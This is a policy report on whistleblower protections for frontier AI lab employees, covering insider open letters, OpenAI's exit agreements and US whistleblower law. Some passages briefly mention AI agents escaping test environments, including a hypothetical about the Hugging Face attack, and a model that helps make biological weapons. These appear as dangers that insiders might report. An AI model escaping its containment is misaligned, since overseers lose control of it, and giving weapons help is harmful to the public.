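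*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports on-the-record comments from two of the researcher's former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees are more worried the more senior they are. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful to an outsider than his percentage, because a board member or regulator could ask to see the plan.

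### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Six weeks earlier, on 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs had published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development, but it did not ask any company to slow down yet.

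akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories that evening, when it had 1,134 entries. Coxon was among them. So were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter disclosed even less than Coxon did. Anthropic had already published research in June on how much of its code its own models were writing and on the lack of any way to pace the acceleration. The chief executive signed the letter, so it was hardly a report against the company, and nobody needed whistleblower protection for its contents. Yet 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have wanted only to avoid attention online, but others may have doubted that their employer would welcome their signature.

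The letter is good evidence of what many well-placed people believe. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, thought it was too mild to show even that. thezvi quotes his complaint that "emerging risks" could mean either models breaking out of test environments or machines replacing humanity, so signatories and readers could understand the phrase differently.

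### Forecasts and the people who make them

Sceptics have a good case that a forecast of doom is an opinion, and that an opinion isn't evidence of misconduct even when it comes from inside a lab. The forecasts are also inconsistent. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of the AI. The second outcome is included in the first and can't be more likely, so the researchers can't have held these numbers very firmly.

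People who take safety jobs at AI labs may also have been unusually worried before they arrived. The letter gives some support for this. By a rough count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed it by the evening of 28 July, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic has always recruited people who care about safety, so the gap may reflect who works there more than what they have seen. But the count was made within a day of the letter's publication, and many employees may not have heard of it.

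Selection does not explain everything. Coxon never worked in safety, and Mint reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI colleague, called him a "normal researcher". Many of the signatories build products or train models and stand to lose money if development slows. But they all chose to work at companies that expect AI to transform the world, and people who find that idea silly mostly work elsewhere.

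These objections are a reason to discount an insider's predictions, but they apply much less to an insider's evidence. A test log has the same contents whether the engineer who hands it over is anxious or calm. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives set aside staff warnings about loosely supervised tests. That report concerned particular warnings and decisions, so readers can assess it without taking a view on extinction.

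### Present harms

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination in automated decisions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps and questions several of them. For example, critics say the talk feeds hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people worry about reckless development.

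Hoes and Gilardi found experimentally that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The review notes that this is evidence against the idea that existential risk distracts individual readers from current harms, but that it does not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

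A statute that protects only warnings of catastrophe leaves out an employee who finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified women. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses whistleblower protection as a way of exposing discrimination and bias, which outsiders struggle to detect when companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Some of the experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) thought such protection might work particularly well for bias, discrimination and misinformation. Several others doubted that it would do much in practice, because whistleblowers in other fields had often suffered retaliation despite being protected. Legislators can answer the objection that existential risk distracts from present harms by covering both, as the Right to Warn letter did when it listed entrenched inequality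 alongside extinction.

### Agreement among people who disagree about the risk

People who don't fear extinction from AI also support protecting insiders. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like electricity, wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with forecasters who think AI could transform the world within a decade. Both sides wanted stronger whistleblower protections and agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, whatever AI's eventual limits.

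One of those forecasters, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had formed a similar alliance in 2024 with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who disagreed with him about much of AI policy. Their joint proposal included whistleblower protections, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Bullock and Arnold suggest that libertarian-minded commentators accept such laws because they burden companies so little. A company can train and sell whatever it likes, as long as it doesn't punish people who make lawful reports.

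There is less agreement on how speculative a danger can be before the law stops protecting people who report it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that experts disagree widely about the nature and timing of AI risks, which could make it hard to prove a "substantial and specific danger", the test in some existing laws. It describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would suit someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, but someone who thinks the chance is negligible may see it as permission for any frightened employee to disclose company secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that the narrower test will probably leave "highly speculative future harms" unprotected, "for better or worse". Coxon's fears about the end of the decade would probably fail that test, while a record of AI agents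 escaping from a test environment would have a good chance of passing it.

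## What would protected whistleblower rights cover?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter setting out what they thought insiders needed. TIME counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. Of the seven who gave their names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind listed a current job at a frontier lab. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

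The signatories argued that labs have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that unusual corporate structures, such as the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, would not change this. They said that until governments oversaw the labs effectively, employees would be among the few people able to hold the labs to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from doing so. In an example reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, signatory Jacob Hilton said that OpenAI had a thorough written safety framework, but that staff who lacked the time to carry it out properly might have nobody to tell except OpenAI.

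The letter asked companies for promises. A company can withdraw a promise, as Anthropic later did with its commitment to pause, whereas an employee can enforce a statutory right in court. Legislators who want to help insiders therefore have to decide how much of the letter to turn into law.

### The four principles

Under the first principle, a lab would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits a person had already earned. The principle was a response to OpenAI's exit agreements. It is fairly narrow because it covers only criticism about risks. On its own, it would not stop a lab from firing a critic or cancelling their unvested shares.

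Under the second principle, current and former staff would have a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" means that staff could check for themselves that the company couldn't identify them. Having several recipients helps because a board may side with its executives, a regulator may not understand the technology, and an independent organisation usually can't order anyone to do anything.

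The third principle is a culture of open criticism. Staff could discuss risks with the public as well as with the board, regulators and independent experts, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. An employee could say publicly that the lab rushes its safety tests, but could not publish how it trained a model.

Under the fourth principle, a lab would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that whistleblowers should reveal no more than necessary and start with an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go straight to the public. They did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed.

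OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important, but it neither accepted nor rejected the principles. Google DeepMind did not comment. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, criticised the signatories for writing about legal agreements instead of dangers such as bias, misinformation and loss of control. The signatories could have said more about those dangers in general terms, but the agreements covered what they had seen inside the labs, which outsiders could not have supplied.

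### Who is protected, and for reporting what?

A law based on these principles must specify whom it protects, what they may report and to whom, how sure they must be, what they can recover after retaliation, and whether they can report anonymously or receive financial rewards. Bommasani and colleagues modelled their account of these choices on the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Their California report concentrates on who is protected, what they can report, and through which channels. They deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, though they call both essential.

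The narrowest laws protect only employees, which keeps the rules simple and costs companies less than wider coverage, but leaves out many of the people who test models. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide written for the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a policy research group, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend also protecting outside evaluators, board members, job applicants, people who help a whistleblower, and close relatives whom a company might punish in the whistleblower's place. AIWI notes that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection beyond current employees only to former employees and independent contractors.

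When a safety tester reports a dangerous result, the employer can argue in some states that the report is "duty speech", part of the tester's ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want the law to cover duty speech explicitly. Otherwise, the people most likely to find a fault could have the weakest protection for reporting it.

The narrowest option for which topics to cover is to protect only reports of lawbreaking, but this leaves out dangers that no law forbids. The broadest is to protect any concern about risk, which could let employees reveal secrets over a general disagreement with the company. Legislators have several options in between. One is to protect warnings about lawful dangers only if the company has broken its own policies, but a lab could then reduce its exposure by writing weaker policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California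 Policy Working Group*, objected that the draft California report seemed to take this approach. The final report mentions breaches of company policy only as an example.

Another option is to protect only reports about dangers of a certain size or kind. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* tests an early draft of SB 53 with an imaginary case. A lab finds that its model can guide terrorists in building and using conventional explosives, hides the finding and publishes false test results. The draft probably would not have protected an employee who reported this, because conventional explosives were not among its four listed routes to disaster. The final law also lists particular routes, and Ganz and Koch recommend not specifying any.

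The alternative is the "substantial and specific danger" standard. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, apply it to the attack on Hugging Face. They imagine an employee who saw beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and told a government body. The likely damage might have been far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the danger could still have been substantial and specific. They add that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. A lower threshold will mean more reports to review, including some about dangers that turn out to be minor.

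### Who may receive a report, and how sure must the whistleblower be?

A law that protected only internal reports would keep company secrets safest, but it would do little for an employee whose managers were the problem. Most proposals therefore also protect reports to public authorities. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, which would assure companies that officials were handling their secrets properly and give whistleblowers more reason to think that someone would act. Without one, they warn, a report might reach an agency where nobody knows who should deal with it.

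The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, if labs fear leaks, the law could protect only reports made to a single designated agency. This would reassure the labs, but an employee who reported to the wrong official might lose all protection, and the system would depend on that agency's competence and independence. Ganz and Koch would protect reports to attorneys general, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. They also want the agencies to have access to technical experts who can help officials understand evidence such as test logs.

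Whistleblower law also needs a standard for reports that turn out to be wrong. Requiring proof would protect hardly anyone, because most employees see only part of the evidence. A good-faith standard, which Illinois law uses for public dangers, would protect anyone who was sincere, even if their belief was unreasonable. The usual compromise is to require a reasonable belief. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would have believed the same thing. An engineer who misread a log and reported an escaping AI agent would still be protected if a competent colleague could have misread it too.

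This test works better for mistakes of fact than for forecasts about AI, about which equally expert people disagree. Ganz and Koch also want the law to ignore motive, because employers often attack a whistleblower's reasons for speaking out.

### Remedies, anonymity and money

The simplest remedy for retaliation is to give people their jobs back or pay their lost wages. At a frontier lab, this may fall far short of what an employee lost. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Back pay based on salary alone would replace about half of that income. Ganz and Koch want the law to include equity explicitly and to double back pay. They also propose fines set as a share of company revenue, criminal penalties for managers who retaliate, and court orders to stop retaliation while a case continues.

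Foreign employees who lose their jobs can also lose their right to stay in the United States, which makes it harder to pursue a case. Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers with a plausible claim stay temporarily. California could not grant this by itself because immigration is a federal matter.

Strong remedies can encourage abuse. Ganz and Koch propose that courts presume any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, which gives someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work a reason to file a report first. The employer could still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A weaker presumption would protect companies from some bad claims, but more genuine whistleblowers would have to prove their managers' motives.

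Legislators could also let whistleblowers report anonymously and offer them financial rewards, as Beri and Baker (2026) recommend in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. Without these measures, people with a lot to lose might stay silent. Anonymity can prevent retaliation altogether, but investigators may not know whom to question, and in a small team the contents of a report may reveal who wrote it. Rewards can make up for a ruined career, but may also attract weak claims from people hoping for a payment.

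### The companies' case against public disclosure

The hardest choice is whether to protect someone who gives a lab's confidential information to the press or the public. Labs have good reasons to resist this, and some supporters of whistleblower laws share them.

One reason to limit protection is the risk of theft of trade secrets, information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. The Institute for Law & AI, which supports new protections, warns that a law covering every disclosure about frontier models would let a company take a competitor's secrets by hiring someone with access to them. Those secrets include a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Labs would also have less reason to pay for research if competitors could soon get the results for free.

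Publication can also harm the public. Suppose an employee discovers that a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon and posts the full exchange online as proof. The post might help more people make the weapon than the model would have, particularly if the lab had not yet released the model. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that foreign powers could use published details to reproduce a dangerous capability.

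Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, was more concerned about trust among colleagues. thezvi quotes his argument that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. Achiam said that lab leaders had for years let employees talk publicly about catastrophic risk as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety researchers might publish what they heard, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, which could leave fewer people in a position to notice the dangers the right was meant to expose.

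Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues had brought her into discussions about product launches knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people will accept an objection made inside the company, but weaker evidence about Achiam's main fear, that someone in the meeting would later publish what others had said. thezvi doubted that employees had been as free as Achiam claimed, since OpenAI's current staff did not talk in public as though they could express views like his.

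### Can people warn the public without giving away secrets?

One answer to the companies is to require staged reporting. The signatories had agreed to use an anonymous process first if an adequate one existed, so "carte blanche" was an exaggeration. According to thezvi, two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that the aim was to get the labs to create such a process. A lab has more reason to build a good one if staff may go public without it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar model from the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who prefers internal reporting but thinks it reasonable for employees to report externally if the company does not respond.

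Each stage of the reporting process needs a deadline and some test of whether it has failed. Without them, a lab could delay its answer until after a release, or an employee who disliked the answer could declare that the process had failed. The EU's whistleblowing directive, which Ganz and Koch cite as a model for investigating bodies, requires an acknowledgement within seven days and a substantive reply within three months, but three months is too long if the lab plans to release the model next week.

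Whistleblowers could also send secret evidence to government officials cleared to see it. Bommasani and colleagues think sharing companies' sensitive commercial information with the government carries little risk if the government keeps it secure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that a future government-led AI project have an emergency channel, modelled on the one US intelligence agencies use for urgent threats, and a protected way for technical staff to dissent.

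Directing disclosures to cleared recipients would address most worries about theft and the release of dangerous details, but American trade secret law protects such disclosures only in part. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer are immune from liability only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who privately showed a regulator trade secrets as evidence of a danger that broke no law could not rely on that immunity. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* recommends letting whistleblowers share trade secrets with the relevant oversight bodies.

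Officials may also ignore a report, lack the power to act on it, or favour the company. Publicity sometimes makes them act. In 2018 Christopher Wylie revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed. He risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements by speaking out.

A whistleblower can also tell the public that a danger exists without explaining how to reproduce it. In the biological weapon example, the employee could say that the model had failed a particular safety test and that executives planned to release it anyway, without revealing the prompts or answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar limit for staff who report to inspectors under an AI treaty. They could describe a suspected violation in general terms and suggest what to investigate,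 but could share models, data or code only through technology that kept them confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) divides companies' own disclosures similarly, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties.

This compromise is the best available, but a warning without documents is easier to dismiss, as Jacob Coxon found. A willing regulator could help by examining the evidence privately and confirming in public that the danger was real.

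Even a carefully limited warning may breach a contract, because the fact that a model failed a test can be confidential. Companies and employees can also disagree about what counts as a breach. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it said they had mishandled sensitive information. One of them said the company had told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that a company under voluntary rules will share only what it wants to. If so, a right to go public will not cover most of the important information if it excludes everything a company calls confidential.

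### The principle with least support in law

American law gives the least support to the fourth principle, that labs should not punish people for publishing confidential information after other routes have failed. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper. Judge Silverman held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to supervisors, Congress, and federal regulators or law enforcement, and that "Leaks to the media are not protected." Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes a similar result in a case brought by the product-testing company UL. The judge agreed that what a man named Callington had told The New York Times was a matter of public interest, but found that whistleblower laws did not protect him from liability for disclosing UL's confidential information.

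Even Ganz and Koch do not ask legislators to protect public disclosure. They note that international best practice protects it when a danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed, but they call such protection "unprecedented in the US". That is slightly too strong, since the Supreme Court sided in 2015 with a federal air marshal who had gone to a reporter, though he worked for the government rather than a private company.

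The third principle, open criticism without trade secrets, has limited legal support too, because a private employer can often dismiss someone for criticising it in public. Someone who publishes trade secrets may also face a lawsuit or criminal charges. A lab could promise not to sue, but it could not stop prosecutors from bringing charges.

thezvi, who supported the rest of the letter, thought the fourth principle went too far and doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He still thought it reasonable to ask labs not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm. In a real emergency, he argued, employees should break confidentiality and accept the consequences.

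## How have contracts and equity kept AI employees silent?

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company risked losing equity they had already earned. Employees at technology companies regard vested shares as their own property. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### OpenAI's exit agreements

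OpenAI's staff owned units in a holding company, one of several entities under the name Aestas, rather than ordinary shares they could sell on a stock market. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) opens by warning that the mission comes before profit and that the company may never make a profit. According to Vox, under the holding-company documents, departing employees would lose their vested units, which they had already earned, unless they signed a general release within 60 days. The documents also allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

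When an employee resigned, OpenAI sent a letter explaining that they had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units (OpenAI, 2024). A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but the General Release that OpenAI then supplied was also a promise to keep quiet. It lapsed unless the employee signed within seven days.

Anyone who signed agreed not to disparage OpenAI or its officers, employees or investors to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm their reputations. The promise lasted for life and made no general exception for true statements.

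The terms were also secret. Former employees could discuss them only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or immediate family, and were liable if any of those people talked. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them.

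In return, former employees kept their vested units and received nothing else. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take the units back, claim damages and recover its legal fees. By signing the release, employees also gave up claims over whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed. An employee punished for raising a concern could therefore lose the right to sue over the punishment.

Vox obtained emails showing how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a release. When one asked for another week, a representative replied that they had to sign the release within seven days. Another representative warned someone who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". One former employee hired a lawyer and refused the first agreement. OpenAI then sent papers with a different threat, to exclude people who did not sign from future tender offers.

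In a tender offer, a private company arranges a sale so that staff can turn their equity into cash. Someone shut out of all these sales might own millions of dollars in equity and be unable to spend any of it. OpenAI could carry out its threat to exclude people and still say truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. He refused to sign the release. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. In a discussion simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that it would have made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not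 yet sure what he would want to say.

Because he had not signed, he could talk about the offer. The secrecy clause had kept the story out of the press for years, but his public comments helped Piper report it on 17 May 2024.

After his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI. He could say that he distrusted the company, but he could not freely reveal what he had seen there. When he helped to organise the Right to Warn letter that June, his only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin. The signatories may also have had little more to reveal.

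### The company's reversal

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it would not do so if people refused to sign, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding-company papers in April 2023, and Kwon had signed an exit letter containing the 60-day condition. A company's lawyers would not usually add a clause like this without telling anyone, although executives do sign long documents without reading them in full.

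Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew, in a declaration supporting a brief by former staff (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). The accusation went untested because the judge declined to accept the brief. The judge found that its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions before the court, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*.

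On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. The promise covered Kokotajlo, so he did not have to give up the money he had risked. According to CNBC, the memo also said that the company would not enforce non-disparagement terms or promises not to recruit its staff. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees.

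In *OpenAI Fallout*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) doubted that a memo could bind OpenAI when nobody had signed a new contract, and pointed out that the company still controlled the tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. That reassured people who had joined a competitor, but not people who had criticised OpenAI. In June 2024 the company went further and told staff that current and former employees could take part in its annual tender offers on equal terms.

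Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Equity can discourage criticism even without such a clause. Markov told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if the lawsuit he was supporting succeeded. New employees have a different reason to wait before objecting, because equity usually starts to vest only after several months. Mills noted that, unlike Jacob Coxon, earlier researchers who resigned over safety left after years of work, presumably with vested stock. OpenAI reportedly abolished its own six-month wait in December 2025 (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI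 ends new hire vesting restriction*). The stated aim was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. The change may also reduce what new staff stand to lose by objecting early.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's old contracts had been legal, a question the company's promises about the future had not settled. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported on their seven-page letter, which covered employment contracts as well as exit papers. The whistleblowers objected that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also objected to the secrecy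 of the agreements and to terms that made employees give up government whistleblower rewards.

The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone stayed silent, and the rule also applies to companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 over separation agreements that allowed employees to report to the government but made them waive any reward for doing so.

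OpenAI's 2024 release had a similar structure. It expressly allowed former employees to file charges with any state or federal agency and to give it information, which weakens the claim that this version barred such reports outright. But they had to waive any money they might recover through an agency's action. OpenAI could argue that the waiver covered only payments from the company, since one passage is limited in that way, but another is not.

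The permission to talk to agencies was also easy to miss because it appeared in a paragraph about lawsuits. A later paragraph forbade former employees to disclose any proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent. A lawyer could reconcile the two paragraphs, but someone with seven days to sign might not have found one in time.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. That August, Grassley asked the company how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had granted each request. The answers would have shown whether OpenAI had used the consent requirement to control what regulators learned.

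By early December 2026 the SEC had announced no finding or penalty over the complaint. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence does not mean it approved the contracts.

### Terms that American law will not enforce

American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that stops someone from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities, because it would help conceal the crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity under federal and state trade secret law to people who confidentially show trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. The immunity also covers court filings under seal.

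The Act requires employers to mention this immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or to refer there to a policy document that explains it. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee for misusing a trade secret, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee. OpenAI's 2024 release does not mention the immunity in its own text.

A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* points to two further limits. Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code restricts exit agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it requires non-disparagement clauses that restrict talk about workplace conditions to state that employees may still discuss such acts. OpenAI's release exempted information about sexual harassment or abuse but lacked the broader statement. In 2023 the National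 Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to act together over pay and conditions, ruled that employers may not even offer many workers a severance agreement with sweeping secrecy and non-disparagement terms. That protection generally excludes managers and supervisors, and a board with different members could reverse the ruling. A Google DeepMind employee in London would have to rely on British law instead.

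Most of these rules depend on a suspected breach of law, so they do little for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Rule 21F-17 would help that person only if the facts also suggested a securities violation, such as misleading investors about safety tests. The rules also offer little protection for statements to the press. The trade secrets immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or public posts, and a former employee who tells a newspaper that a lab rushes its safety work may not be disclosing anything unlawful. OpenAI's non-disparagement clause was therefore most likely to hold up in court against a former employee who warned the public about a danger that broke no law.

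Even there, OpenAI might have lost. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post by someone who had not seen the contracts, argued that a company cannot impose new terms without offering a new benefit. OpenAI offered only units that employees had already earned. The company could reply that employees had earned those units under grant agreements that always required a release. The outcome might then have depended on whether "release of claims" could include a lifelong promise of silence. Mowshowitz consulted someone who writes such agreements for a living. This person defended much of OpenAI's approach as standard practice, but did not think it fair to read the phrase that broadly.

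### Why an unenforceable clause can still work

An employee deciding whether to speak does not know how a court would rule. Suppose a former researcher holds $2 million in units, and a lawyer says there is a 90% chance that the clause is void. The remaining 10% chance of losing the units is an expected loss of $200,000, before legal fees, and most people would not accept that to give one critical interview.

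OpenAI's release made a challenge even riskier by sending disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, where each side would pay half the cost and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. If an arbitrator struck out one clause, the rest of the agreement would remain in force, so the company had little to lose by including a term it could not enforce. A penalty like Monolith's $225,000 would also have been small for a company then worth about $80 billion.

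Secrecy made the problem worse, because former employees who could not discuss the agreement had trouble finding others to share a lawyer with, or learning that someone had already refused to sign. In the discussion that simeon_c started, one participant said they had met many people who seemed constrained by non-disclosure agreements, even ones without a non-disparagement clause. These people were unsure what the law allowed, so they tended to share almost nothing about the organisation. This is one person's impression, but it fits OpenAI's case, in which most departing employees signed.

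A company can reduce this effect by telling people clearly that it will not enforce a term, as OpenAI eventually did. This reassures employees less when it comes from executives whose earlier explanations they have reason to doubt.

### What a narrower clause could protect

Labs have good reasons to require confidentiality. They have to prevent theft of their models and methods, protect customers' private data, and keep attackers from learning about unfixed security flaws. Ordinary non-disclosure agreements serve these purposes and cause little controversy. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had signed OpenAI's at least three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk. He thought such agreements were reasonable because he could still discuss what he had learned from other sources, and he found non-disparagement clauses far more troubling.

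None of these reasons requires a ban on criticism. A non-disparagement clause protects a company's reputation, even from opinions based on public facts. A mutual clause that both sides negotiate to end a dispute is easier to justify, especially if the employee receives new money for signing, but it still deprives the public of a possible warning.

OpenAI also defined proprietary information much more broadly than its security required. The definition included policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices and even "philosophies", so a former employee who said that a safety team had lost half its staff might have breached the contract.

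A narrower confidentiality clause could list what the company needs to protect, such as model weights, source code, training methods, customer data, unreleased products and instructions that would help someone cause harm. The same paragraph could state that employees may take any safety concern to a public authority or a lawyer without telling the company first and without giving up a whistleblower reward. The agreement would not be secret, and employees would keep their vested equity whether or not they signed it.

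Companies could still reasonably object in some cases. Disclosing that an unreleased model failed a test could reveal to competitors what it can do, or suggest to attackers where to look. The clause could keep such results confidential for a limited time while allowing employees to report them to a regulator immediately. That would work only if a regulator had the power and expertise to act on the report.

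## Which warnings does American law protect today?

The United States has no general federal statute that protects private-sector employees who report dangers. The rights of a worker at an AI laboratory depend on what the report is about, who receives it, which state's employment law applies, and whether the worker is an employee or a contractor. Two people who give the same warning can therefore have different rights if one works in New York and the other in San Francisco.

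### Fraud against investors

Securities laws are the federal laws most likely to help lab staff. At listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule. To be protected, the report must go to a federal agency, Congress, or a supervisor or investigator inside the company, not to the press, as the two Boeing auditors learned. Employees who face retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. Google and Meta staff have long had these rights, and Anthropic's staff gained them when the company went public in November 2026.

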